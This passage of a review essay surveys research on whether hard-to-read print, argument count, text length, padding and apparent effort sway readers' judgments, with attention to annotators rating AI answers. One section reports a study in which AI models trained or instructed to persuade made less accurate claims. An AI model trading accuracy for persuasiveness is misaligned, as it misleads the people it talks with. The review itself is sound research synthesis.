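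The difference between those gaps was significant in a one-sided test, but a Bayes factor in the same paper favored, by about 6 to 1, the view that the font did not change the framing effect. Both percentages also moved toward 50%, so the gap may have shrunk because some readers found the text annoying and chose at random.

Meyer and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their own data on football bets. People usually bet too often on the favorite, and hard-to-read print lowered the share who did so from 61.5% to 60.0% across more than 12,000 participants. The drop was clear in only one of the three versions of the question.

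### Where the extra time goes

Hard-to-read print slows people down a little. In the four trick-problem experiments that recorded time, people took about 53 seconds with hard-to-read print and 50 with clear print. If hard-to-read print prompted careful reasoning, it should add more than three seconds. Researchers have also looked for other signs of careful reasoning.

Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, found that people took longer to answer when the print was hard to read, even after reading time was subtracted. The researchers argue that the delay is therefore partly extra thinking. Yet people with hard-to-read print did not change their answers more often and were no less confident in them. The researchers suggest that most people spent the extra time justifying their first answer.

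They found higher accuracy among the most able participants, but Meyer and colleagues later failed to find this pattern in much larger samples. A study of pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, also found no effect of the font.

The lack of a drop in confidence is a problem for the alarm theory, since people who feel uneasy about a problem should be less sure of their answers. Alter and colleagues had reported lower confidence with difficult print, but in separate groups who either did a task that involved no reasoning or predicted how they would do on the problems without solving them. Thompson and colleagues tested confidence more directly by asking people about answers they had given.

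### Does difficult print help people remember?

The idea that difficulty helps has better support in research on learning. People remember material better when they space out their study sessions or have to produce part of an answer themselves, even though both feel harder at the time. Psychologists call these *desirable difficulties*. In 2011 Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported that hard-to-read fonts have the same effect. In a lab experiment, people remembered more of what they read in these fonts. High school students who got class materials in these fonts for a semester also did better on their assessments.

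By 2015 several other teams had reported similar benefits, and Meyer and colleagues thought that difficult print might help memory even though it did not help reasoning, because slower reading alone could improve memory. But Xie and colleagues pooled 39 experiments in 2018 and found an average effect on learning that was trivial and possibly zero. In a memory test modeled on the 2011 experiment, Korn and colleagues had 59 people study facts about three unfamiliar birds. Participants remembered 55% of the facts in either font.

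Some researchers still hoped to find a font with the right amount of difficulty. In 2018, a team of academics in psychology, marketing and design released Sans Forgetica, a font with back-slanted letters and gaps in the strokes, and said that it improved memory. In their lab study, 96 students remembered 69% of word pairs in the new font, 68% in an ordinary font and 61% in two other difficult fonts. In an online study with 303 students, recall was 57% with Sans Forgetica and 50% with Arial. The team did not publish either study in a peer-reviewed journal, though the font received wide media coverage.

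*Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, by Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, reports four experiments on the font with 882 people. In the first, readers rated it harder to read than Arial, at 3.04 against 2.32 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. The other three tested memory.

| Test | People | Sans Forgetica | Arial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of word pairs | 156 | 40% | 51% |
| Facts from prose passages | 300 | 75% | 73% |
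| Concepts from prose passages (preregistered) | 275 | 38% | 37% |

The word pairs appeared for only a tenth of a second each, so the font may have done worse there because people could not make out the words in time. For the prose passages, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points in either direction. Taylor and colleagues tested memory within minutes, but one study by other researchers found a larger benefit from difficult fonts after two weeks, so these fonts may still help long-term memory. That benefit would matter little to someone who reads two answers and immediately chooses between them.

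### Would rougher text make a rater more careful?

Making text harder to read probably doesn't make people think harder. The evidence that hard-to-read print improves reasoning comes mainly from small early studies, and the large replications found effects close to zero. The persuasion experiment is the most relevant to raters, but none of the large replications repeated it. It comes from the same paper as two results that failed to replicate, which is a reason to give it little weight until someone repeats it.

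Even if the alarm theory is partly right, it gives employers little reason to expect that hard-to-read text will make raters think harder. The theory requires readers to blame their difficulty on the material. An annotator who sees hundreds of answers in faint gray italics would soon blame the software instead and get used to the font. If only one of two answers were hard to read, the annotator might like it less. Vogel and colleagues' participants found faint text much uglier, and Oppenheimer's readers thought slightly less of an author whose essay was in a difficult font.

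The advice still circulates. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) found a new *Harvard Business Review* article recommending harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools so that people will catch more errors. Collins traces this advice to the 2007 paper, which by then had 1,442 citations, while the two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139.

These experiments changed only the print, so they don't show how readers respond to clumsy prose, where the extra effort goes into working out the meaning. Sirota and colleagues' second experiment suggests a simpler way for a company to get more careful ratings, which is to ask raters to pay attention and reflect. Their participants answered only a short set of questions, so it's unclear whether the request would still work on an annotator's two-hundredth comparison of the day.

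## Do more arguments persuade, whatever their quality?

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, even when the arguments were weak, if the issue would not affect the students personally. When it would, the quality of the arguments mattered instead, and adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive. This result is the standard example of the *number-of-arguments cue*, in which readers treat a larger number of arguments as a reason to agree, whatever their quality. The cue fits a well-developed theory of persuasion, but the direct evidence for it comes from a few small experiments in the 1980s, and their results conflict.

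### Two routes to a changed mind

The *elaboration likelihood model* assumes that people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine every message they receive (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*). *Elaboration* is thinking about the merits of a message by relating it to what one already knows. It ranges from no thought at all to careful scrutiny of every argument. If the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform, for example, one citizen might read about it, consult a tax lawyer and recalculate their own taxes. Another might support it because they trust the Secretary, without weighing or remembering the arguments for it.

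How much a person elaborates depends on their motivation and their ability. People are more motivated when the issue has consequences for them, which psychologists call *involvement*, and when they enjoy thinking hard. They are more able when they know something about the topic, nothing is distracting them and the message is clear. Motivation alone isn't enough. A patient may care a great deal whether a treatment is safe but, without medical knowledge, still have to rely on the doctor's reputation.

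When people are highly motivated and able to think about a message, they change their minds through the *central route*, by judging its arguments. Otherwise any change comes mostly through the *peripheral route*, in response to cues such as an attractive or expert speaker. These cues gradually matter more as people think less about the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among them. In slides published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), Petty suggests that people who are thinking very little might count the items of information instead of evaluating them.

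The model also allows one feature of a message to work in several ways. A beautiful woman in a shampoo advertisement can be a pleasant cue for an inattentive viewer and evidence about the shampoo for an attentive one. Likewise, nine arguments could persuade a careless reader because there are nine of them, and a careful reader because they contain more good reasons. An experiment that used only strong arguments could not separate these explanations. If the arguments are weak, adding more of them should make the careless reader more persuaded and the careful reader less, because the careful reader has more to reject.

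### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) ran that test in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. They asked 168 students to read a message in favor of requiring seniors to take a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some students learned that the policy would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Petty and Cacioppo had chosen the arguments by pretesting and had checked that the strong and weak ones were about equally easy to understand. The students then rated the policy on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and afterward listed their thoughts.

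Students who expected the exam in ten years agreed more after nine arguments than after three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Quality did influence students who expected the exam the following year. The number of arguments had no overall effect on them, because nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, while nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

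The theory predicts this pattern, but each of the eight versions of the task had only about 21 readers, so the published effects are probably too large.

The experiment also can't show that the students counted the arguments. Nine arguments take up more space than three, so students who only noticed that the text was long would have responded in the same way.

Marketing researchers have adopted the finding as a general rule. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (2025) cites the 1984 paper for the heuristic "the more arguments, the better" and uses it to hypothesize that companies can make customers feel safer about a purchase by including more arguments in their social media posts.

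### Other experiments on number

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had already varied the number of arguments, but with the opposite expectation. She treated the number as part of the content, which only a careful reader would respond to. Her theory, later called the *heuristic-systematic model*, also separates careful evaluation from quick judgment. In *systematic processing*, people work through the arguments, while in *heuristic processing* they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts can usually be trusted" or "people generally agree with people they like".

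Chaiken gave 183 students a transcript in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then offered two or six arguments for an unpopular position. The position was either that people should sleep less than eight hours a night or that the academic year should have three terms. Half the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

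Among the students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions more than two did. Chaiken's test statistics imply a $d$ of about 0.46. Among the other students the difference was not significant, with a $d$ of about 0.25. These results don't show that the number of arguments mattered more to the students with more at stake, which would appear to contradict the 1984 result. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. The test for an *interaction*, meaning a difference in the effect between the groups, was far from significant ($p$ = 0.24). Chaiken's data are compatible with a modest benefit from extra arguments in both groups.

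In a second experiment, 80 students read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. When the proposed change was years away, the likable speaker's single argument moved opinions by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, and the unlikable speaker's five moved them by 2.18. When the change was close, the five arguments moved opinions slightly more, by 3.73 points to 2.78, but that difference was not significant. The interaction between timing and message was significant this time. Because the experiment always paired more arguments with a less likable speaker, it can't isolate the effect of the number of arguments. Still, if readers with little at stake do count arguments, the count mattered less here than whether they liked the speaker.

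*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, the most direct later test, found that the number of arguments had no significant effect on any measure, either alone or in combination with involvement. Students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and the researchers tried to raise some students' involvement by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The students who could vote did report being more involved. The researchers suggest that mentioning a final exam made everyone read diligently, including the low-involvement group. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the 1984 theory predicted that more arguments would help in the low-involvement group.

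### More words, same arguments

Petty and Cacioppo's longer messages also contained more arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, separated the effect of length from that of the number of arguments by giving every reader three arguments and varying only the number of words used to state them. They based their prediction on Chaiken's later work. If strong cases usually come with more detail, people may learn the rule that length implies strength and apply it when they can't judge the arguments themselves.

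In the first session, students had two minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment, and two more to list what they had done about it. Wood and colleagues divided 120 students into three groups by the number of items they had listed. The lowest group had listed fewer than four, and the highest more than six.

One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favor of preservation. The strong version relied on facts from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak version relied on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones averaged 83 words when strong and 71 when weak. The long arguments were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the two lengths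 as similarly strong.

The table shows the results, averaged over the strong and weak messages. Both measures use 15-point scales. A higher opinion score means less support for preservation, and therefore more persuasion. The average before reading was 2.2.

| What students could recall about the topic | Opinion, long message | Opinion, short message | Speaker's expertise, long message | Speaker's expertise, short message |
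|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (39 students) | 5.4 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Some (41 students) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Much (40 students) | 3.5 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 |

Length changed opinions by about 1.5 points among students who could recall little. It hardly affected students who could recall much, who responded to the quality of the arguments instead. Among those who could recall little, quality made no reliable difference, though the weak messages were slightly more persuasive.

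The statistics only partly support the usual summary of this experiment, that length persuades people who know little about a topic. Length had a significant effect in the low-recall group, but its effect did not differ significantly across the three groups ($p$ was about 0.16), and that is the more important test. A more focused test, for a steady decline in the effect of length as recall increased, came closer but also fell short of significance ($p$ just under 0.10). The effect in the low-recall group was about $d = 0.83$, which is probably too high, since only about 20 students in that group read each length.

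Wood and colleagues also did not assign knowledge at random. In a pretest, students who could list more about the environment also cared more about it, with a correlation of 0.51. The low-recall students may therefore have relied on length because they were less interested, not because they were less able to judge the arguments. Wood and colleagues reply that involvement works partly by bringing relevant knowledge to mind. They also found that how much students could recall about an unrelated topic, psychological research, did not predict how far their opinions on preservation moved, so a general tendency to think hard probably doesn't explain the result.

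The ratings of the speaker are harder to fit to the length-implies-strength rule. Overall, readers rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long ($p$ = 0.05), but nearly all of that gain came from the students who could recall the most. Length changed the opinions of students who could recall little, but they did not see the speaker as more expert. They also did not rate the long arguments as significantly more valid, though the rule implies that a long message should seem better argued.

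These averages come from cells of only 8 to 14 people, and the differences between the groups in rated expertise were not significant. If the pattern is real, knowing the subject protects a reader's opinion on the issue better than their opinion of the writer. Someone judging a writer's competence from a text, as annotators often must, could then be swayed by length even on a subject they know.

### What counts as a good argument

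Most experiments on the elaboration likelihood model vary argument quality, and these experiments are the basis for the idea that careful readers respond to quality. In a widely cited example, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that students were influenced mainly by argument quality when the issue was personally relevant and mainly by the speaker's expertise when it was not. Critics have objected to what these researchers mean by quality.

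Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people told to think about it have mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if those thoughts are mostly unfavorable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) repeats an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If the strong arguments in an experiment persuaded careful readers no better than the weak ones, researchers would conclude that the arguments were not properly strong and weak, rather than that the model was wrong. The claim that careful readers respond to quality is therefore close to true by definition.

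The objection applies to only half of the model. The definition doesn't guarantee that quality will matter less to readers with little at stake, or that nine weak arguments will persuade those readers more than three will. Both predictions could have turned out to be false, and the second describes the number-of-arguments cue.

A related criticism is that the researchers' idea of quality mixes two things. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* separates argument strength from argument valence. Roughly, strength is how likely the claimed consequence seems, and valence is how much the reader wants it. In the exam studies, a typical strong argument was that such exams had coincided with a reversal of falling test scores. A typical weak one was that students could compare their achievements with those of students at other schools. The weak argument may be true, but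 students don't find it much of a reason to sit another exam.

Quality in these experiments therefore means how convincing an argument is once people think about it, not whether it is correct. Wood and colleagues came closer to correctness by varying the sources behind the arguments, but they did not test whether readers could spot a false claim. A careful reader who prefers strong arguments to weak ones in these studies could still believe a convincing false claim.

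### One route or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, question the division into two routes. They argue that people treat both cues and arguments as evidence and reason from them in the same way, by combining a rule they already hold with a new fact. For example, someone who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned will accept a ban on freon after learning that freon harms it, and someone who believes that experts are usually right will accept the ban after learning that an expert supports it. The belief that a position with nine arguments behind it is probably right would be another such rule.

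They attribute the earlier results to how easy the information was to take in. In the 13 influential studies they reviewed, the cue was almost always shorter or simpler than the arguments. The cue came before the arguments in nine of the studies and at the same time in the other four. Readers making little effort would then respond to the cue because it was easy, and only readers making more effort would get much from the arguments.

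To test this, Thompson and Kruglanski, with a colleague, used a long cue. Students read a one-page résumé showing that the supporter of an exam policy was either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren. When the exam might be introduced at their own university, students favored it more if the expert supported it (0.22 versus −0.95 on a scale from −4 to 4). When it would affect only distant universities, expertise made no reliable difference. The long cue thus influenced students when the issue could affect them, just as arguments had in earlier studies.

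In a second experiment, all the students had a personal stake, and half had to remember a nine-digit number while reading. Only students without the number favored the policy more when the expert supported it (0.71 versus −0.74). In a third experiment, some students got a page of background and others got two sentences. Remembering the number interfered with students' use of expertise only when the background was long.

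Defenders of the two-route model can reply that it already allows the same information to serve as a cue for one reader and an argument for another. A careful reader who studies a résumé could be treating it as an argument. This flexibility helps the model account for the new results, but it also makes the two theories hard to tell apart by experiment.

The disagreement has little practical effect for length and number. Readers can see both almost at once, so the two theories agree that these cues will influence a reader who is making little effort. The theories differ more about quality. If ease is what counts, hurried readers should also respond to a strong argument when it is short and plain. In the two-route model, hurried readers mostly miss the difference between strong and weak arguments. Wood and colleagues' low-recall students did notice it, rating the strong messages as much more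 valid than the weak ones, but this difference did not carry over to their opinions.

### Replications

Large replications have tested a related part of the theory. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) reported that argument strength had a larger effect on people high in *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy complex thinking, than on people low in it. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) did not find this difference when they repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 3*, a project that tested ten psychology findings at 20 participant pools and online.

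Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, argued that the procedure in Many Labs 3 was poorly suited to showing the effect. They ran it alongside a procedure they had designed in line with earlier research on the model, and the predicted pattern appeared only with theirs.

Ebersole and colleagues then tested both procedures again at nine sites, with 1,219 people. The pattern reappeared with the improved procedure, which gives the original finding some support, but it was much smaller than in Luttrell's experiment and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. They also did not confirm that the improved procedure worked better than the one from Many Labs 3.

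Earlier tests of involvement also had mixed results. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, called the evidence that personal stakes make people process messages without bias "somewhat unstable", and found some support for this effect in two new experiments.

The large replications all varied the quality of the arguments, not their number. They found small but real differences in who responds to quality, but they did not test how nine weak arguments affect an indifferent reader. There appears to be no comparable multi-site replication of the 1984 experiment, and the one direct follow-up on the number of arguments found no effect.

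### Facts per conversation

Recent research on AI persuasion is also relevant to whether the number of arguments matters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 people discuss political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. They used 19 models and 707 issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

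The conversations with the most facts and evidence changed opinions most. Differences in the density of factual claims accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade raised it by up to 27%. Both methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

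Readers who count claims without checking them would produce this pattern, because more claims would persuade them even when fewer were true. Careful readers would also produce it if they weighed each claim, found it plausible and could not tell that it was false. Wood and colleagues' students who could recall little about the topic were in a similar position. The people in these conversations were also replying to the model, so they may have thought harder than the indifferent students in the 1984 study.

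Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models and instructions, not the density of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations, such as their tone or how well the models answered objections, may have contributed to their persuasiveness. A better test would vary the number of claims separately from their quality, as Petty and Cacioppo did, among both people who care about the issue and people who do not.

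## Is longer text usually better, and can readers tell padding from substance?

People usually rate longer texts higher than shorter ones of the same kind, partly because longer texts often are better. But readers also give higher ratings to text padded with words that add nothing. When researchers padded peer reviews to almost three times their original length, experienced reviewers rated them about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Wood and colleagues' low-recall students changed their opinions more after a wordier version of the same arguments. They were relying on length, which often does indicate quality but which a writer can easily add without adding substance.

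### How closely length tracks quality

The link between length and rated quality is strongest for school essays. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between an essay's length and its score. With correlations in that range, the longer of two essays scores higher about 67% to 75% of the time. Among primary school pupils, length correlated at 0.62 with overall ratings but at only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

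Their own data come from upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write an English essay on what makes a good teacher. Trained raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The table covers 1,308 essays on which two raters agreed exactly and omits the rare extreme scores.

| Score | Up to 261 words | 262 to 318 words | 319 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low) | 147 | 33 | 15 |
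| 3 (medium) | 260 | 299 | 204 |
| 4 (high) | 22 | 110 | 218 |

When two essays differ in both score and length group, the longer one has the higher score 84% of the time. Length is therefore about as valid a cue to an essay's score as having a soccer team is to which of two German cities is larger. The 84% may be somewhat high, because the table omits essays on which the raters disagreed.

Extra length stops helping at some point. Cambridge Assessment's *How much should you write in an exam?* (2017) describes a study of 5,000 handwritten answers from an English literature exam for 16-year-olds. Nearly all answers under 200 words received a failing grade. Marks rose with length up to about 700 words, then leveled off.

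AcaWiki's *Size matters* summarizes a 2008 test in which Joshua Blumenstock tried to predict which Wikipedia articles were "featured", the label editors give to the best articles after a detailed review. He compared featured articles with 9,513 random ones. Classifying articles over 2,000 words as featured, and shorter ones as not, was correct 96.3% of the time.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because featured articles were rare in the sample. Lipka and Stein, in *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia*, report one featured article for every six others, so calling every article ordinary would have been right about 86% of the time. When they retested the rule on equal numbers of featured and ordinary articles, all longer than 800 words, it was right 79% of the time for biology and 89% for history, compared with 50% for guessing. Length also helps little in telling apart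 articles of similar size. Among history articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words, a program that used only word count identified no featured articles correctly.

Shoppers' votes on product reviews show a weaker but very consistent link between length and perceived helpfulness. *Automatically Assessing Review Helpfulness* (Kim, Pantel and colleagues, 2006) found a correlation of 0.45 between the length of Amazon reviews and the share of voters who called them helpful. Reviews of MP3 players averaged 82% helpful votes when they were longer than 1,000 characters and 23% when they were shorter than 100. *A Meta-Analysis on the Determinants of Online Review Helpfulness* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2017) lists 26 studies of length, all of which found a positive link. The link is smaller for tourism and hospitality, where *What makes online reviews helpful in tourism and hospitality?* (Hu and Yang, 2021)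 estimated an average effect of 0.218, still more than three times the effect of the reviewer's expertise (0.064).

### Why the link can mislead

None of these figures measures quality independently of readers. The essay raters and the Wikipedia editors could see how long each text was, and helpfulness votes are readers' opinions. If readers merely liked long texts, length and ratings would correlate even if longer texts were no better.

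Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring the students' English ability separately, using grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own views of their writing. Ability correlated with essay length at 0.36, so the longer of two essays came from the more able student about 62 times in 100. Ability and background factors explained 38% of the variation in essay scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Raters therefore gave longer essays higher scores even when the writers were equally able. This may be bias, but the longer essays may also have been better in ways the ability measure missed.

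Even where longer texts are better, length may not be the cause. A student who knows the topic and writes English easily will write more in half an hour, and write it better. Lutz, Pröllochs and Neumann (2019) argue in *The Longer the Better?* that product reviewers who know more or try harder have more to say, and that a long, detailed review is harder to invent. On Wikipedia, a popular topic attracts more editors, who lengthen the article and correct it. When a writer's knowledge produces both length and quality, asking for 300 more words won't increase that knowledge.

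Some definitions of quality favor longer text. Wikipedia requires featured articles to be comprehensive, so a short article on a large subject can't qualify, however accurate and well written it is.

### Padded peer reviews

To test whether length itself raises ratings, researchers have to lengthen a text without improving it. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, using reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They chose ten submitted papers and one review of each, then lengthened each review by hand. They repeated section headings as opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text. The average review grew from 268 to 755 words.

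The 458 evaluators worked on related topics and had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviews. None had seen the original reviews. Each evaluator received one paper and either the short or the long version of its review, chosen at random, and did not know that the study was about length. About 23 people rated each version.

The short reviews averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the padded versions 4.29. A random rating of a padded review was higher than one of the same review without padding about 64% of the time (counting ties as half), a $d$ of about 0.5. The difference was 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and 0.39 among the more senior meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. With only 124 meta-reviewers, the study was too small to show whether seniority reduces the effect.

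Evaluators also rated how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on a five-point scale.

| Statement about the review | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| It covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| It gives the authors constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| It supports its evaluations well | 0.31 |
| It shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

Some of these increases may not be mistakes. The padded reviews put into words some points that the originals covered only by multiple choice, so an evaluator could reasonably find them more complete. The higher ratings for support and understanding are harder to defend, because repeating a claim provides no evidence for it and pasting in an abstract doesn't require understanding the paper.

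For comparison, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the two were similar in length and other evaluators had scored them about equally. Padding had less than half that effect. When two evaluators ranked the same pair of reviews, they disagreed about 30% of the time, excluding ties, so evaluators were far from certain about quality and may have had little else to base their ratings on.

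Goldberg and colleagues mention several limits. The evaluators had volunteered, knew they were in a study and knew that nothing depended on their ratings, so they may have read less carefully than they would with real stakes. People who had reviewed the same paper themselves might also have been harder to impress. The experiment also used only ten reviews, all starting at roughly 200 to 300 words. The result may not hold for a review that is already long, especially if marks for reviews level off as they did in the literature exam.

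Each evaluator saw only one version, so nobody could notice that the long review made the same points as the short one. Annotators who compare two AI answers side by side have a better chance of noticing when the longer one adds no new points.

### Readers who marked length down

Not all readers reward length. In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 84 trainee English teachers to rate nine student essays each, chosen so that the short, medium and long groups had the same expert scores. The trainees gave the short essays 3.11 on average, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was widest among essays that the experts had scored at 2, where the short ones averaged 2.33 and the long ones 1.49.

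One explanation is that the trainees undervalued length, perhaps because they saw learning a language as avoiding mistakes, and longer essays contain more mistakes. But the experts may also have overvalued it. If experts add half a point for length, a long essay they score 3 deserves only 2.5, and a trainee is right to rank it below a short essay scored 3.

Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices would be less biased than highly trained raters. But they cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores were slightly more closely tied to length than novices' were. The experiment had no measure of quality independent of the raters, so it can't show which group was wrong.

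### Explanations that feel satisfying

Padding can also be new but irrelevant information. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. According to The New Atlantis, all groups preferred the good explanations, but the two groups of non-experts also found explanations with the neuroscience more satisfying. The effect was especially strong for bad explanations, where the neuroscience hid obvious flaws.

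The neuroscience versions were also longer, as Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* pointed out, so the extra length might have impressed readers. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this with 322 people in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. People found longer explanations more satisfying, and also those with neuroscience. The two effects were independent, so length did not explain the whole effect of adding neuroscience.

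In a further study, 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation side by side. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Direct comparison therefore helps readers notice poor reasoning, but irrelevant detail can still mislead them.

The same team later found that people also prefer explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation. Language Log lists three replications of the original neuroscience effect by other researchers.

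### When is it a mistake to prefer the longer text?

Preferring a longer text is sensible when the extra words add accurate content that the reader needs. A 150-word exam answer may be too short to show what the student knows, and a longer camera review can report more about battery life or picture quality.

Mudambi and Schuff (2010), in *What Makes a Helpful Review?*, found that length made reviews more helpful for all products, but more so for *search goods*, whose qualities buyers can check before buying, than for *experience goods*, such as music, which buyers have to try. This fits the idea that shoppers value length for the facts it carries. But Dorwat, Namvar and Akhlaghpour (2023), in *Revisiting Review Depth in Search for Helpful Online Reviews*, did not find this difference between product types in 568,454 reviews.

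Extra words can also make a text easier to follow without adding much new content. Definitions, examples and linking words such as "therefore" do this. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence that longer essays typically contain more linking devices, which raise their ratings.

Length seems to help less when a text is hard to follow. Lutz and colleagues tested this on 51,837 Amazon reviews by measuring how often each review switched between praise and criticism. Among reviews with average switching, those one standard deviation longer had about 34% higher odds of a helpful vote. When switching was one standard deviation above average, the increase was only about 13%. These are correlations, and the program that labeled sentences as positive or negative was right only 81% of the time.

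Readers judging which text is clearer or more useful can reasonably prefer words that make a text easier to follow. The right amount of explanation depends on the reader, since a definition that helps a beginner wastes an expert's time. Readers make a mistake when they take clarity as evidence that a text is correct, because a good example can make a false claim as easy to understand as a true one.

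Rating a longer text higher is a mistake when the extra words add nothing. The padded reviews gave the authors no more information, and their extra 487 words take about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. "Longer is better" might still be a good rule for a hurried reader across all the reviews at a conference, but these evaluators had the full review and the paper and could have checked. Irrelevant neuroscience similarly adds facts to an explanation without improving it.

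Most real texts mix these kinds of length, so a rater's preference for the longer answer does not show which kind they were rewarding. Researchers could test this by marking the repeated sentences and seeing whether the ratings fall. Goldberg and colleagues did not do this, so their experiment can't show whether the evaluators missed the padding or noticed it and still gave credit for it.

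## Does the appearance of hard work raise the value people put on a piece of writing?

The evaluators who gave padded peer reviews higher ratings may have thought more work had gone into them. The *effort heuristic* is the tendency to value a work more when it seems to have taken more effort. The name comes from a 2004 paper by Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz, Leaf Van Boven and William Altermatt, who tested the idea on a poem, two paintings and medieval armor. A later team replicated the result for the paintings, but of its two attempts with the poem, the only piece of writing, one failed and the other had mixed results.

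The heuristic should operate only under two conditions. First, quality must be hard to judge directly, since a reader who can see that a proof is wrong won't value it more for the time it took. Second, the reader must have some idea of the effort, either from being told or from signs in the work.

Judging writing by the effort behind it is often sensible. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, argues that, all else being equal, a paper that took a long time to write and revise is usually better, although inspiration sometimes produces excellent work quickly. That condition is hard to meet, though. A writer's fourth draft is usually better than their first, but when two people write on the same topic, the slower one may just be less skilled.

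Extra effort can also make writers value their text more without raising other people's ratings of it. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan under conditions that demanded more or less effort. Those who worked harder rated their own slogans higher (4.84 against 3.95), but 24 independent judges rated the two sets almost the same (2.54 and 2.48). The writers were judging their own work, and people have other reasons to value what they worked hard on, such as not wanting to feel that they wasted the effort. The rest of the evidence concerns other people's effort.

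### Poems, paintings and armor

In Kruger and colleagues' first experiment, people read a poem after being told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. They rated how much they liked it and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those told 18 hours gave higher ratings and higher price estimates.

The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. Everyone rated each painting and then compared the two directly. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as everyone else, though calling oneself an expert is weak evidence of expertise.

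The third experiment tested whether effort matters more when quality is hard to see. People rated pictures of medieval arms and armor. They saw the final piece in either high or low resolution and learned that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on it. The longer time raised ratings, especially when the picture was in low resolution.

Lowering the resolution makes quality harder to judge without changing the object, so this is a neat test. But readers of a difficult text can usually see every word and lack only the knowledge to judge it.

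In all three experiments, the researchers told participants how many hours the work had taken. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so participants may have taken this as a hint about quality that they would not have looked for themselves. The price estimates are also an imperfect measure of quality, because someone might expect 18 hours of work to cost more than 4 without thinking the result is better.

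### What happened when others repeated them

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found support for the painting result but not for the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar platform, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armor experiment, so the evidence that effort matters more when quality is hard to see still comes from the original paper. The FORRT replication atlas, a public database of repeated studies, lists no other replication in its entry on *The effort heuristic*.

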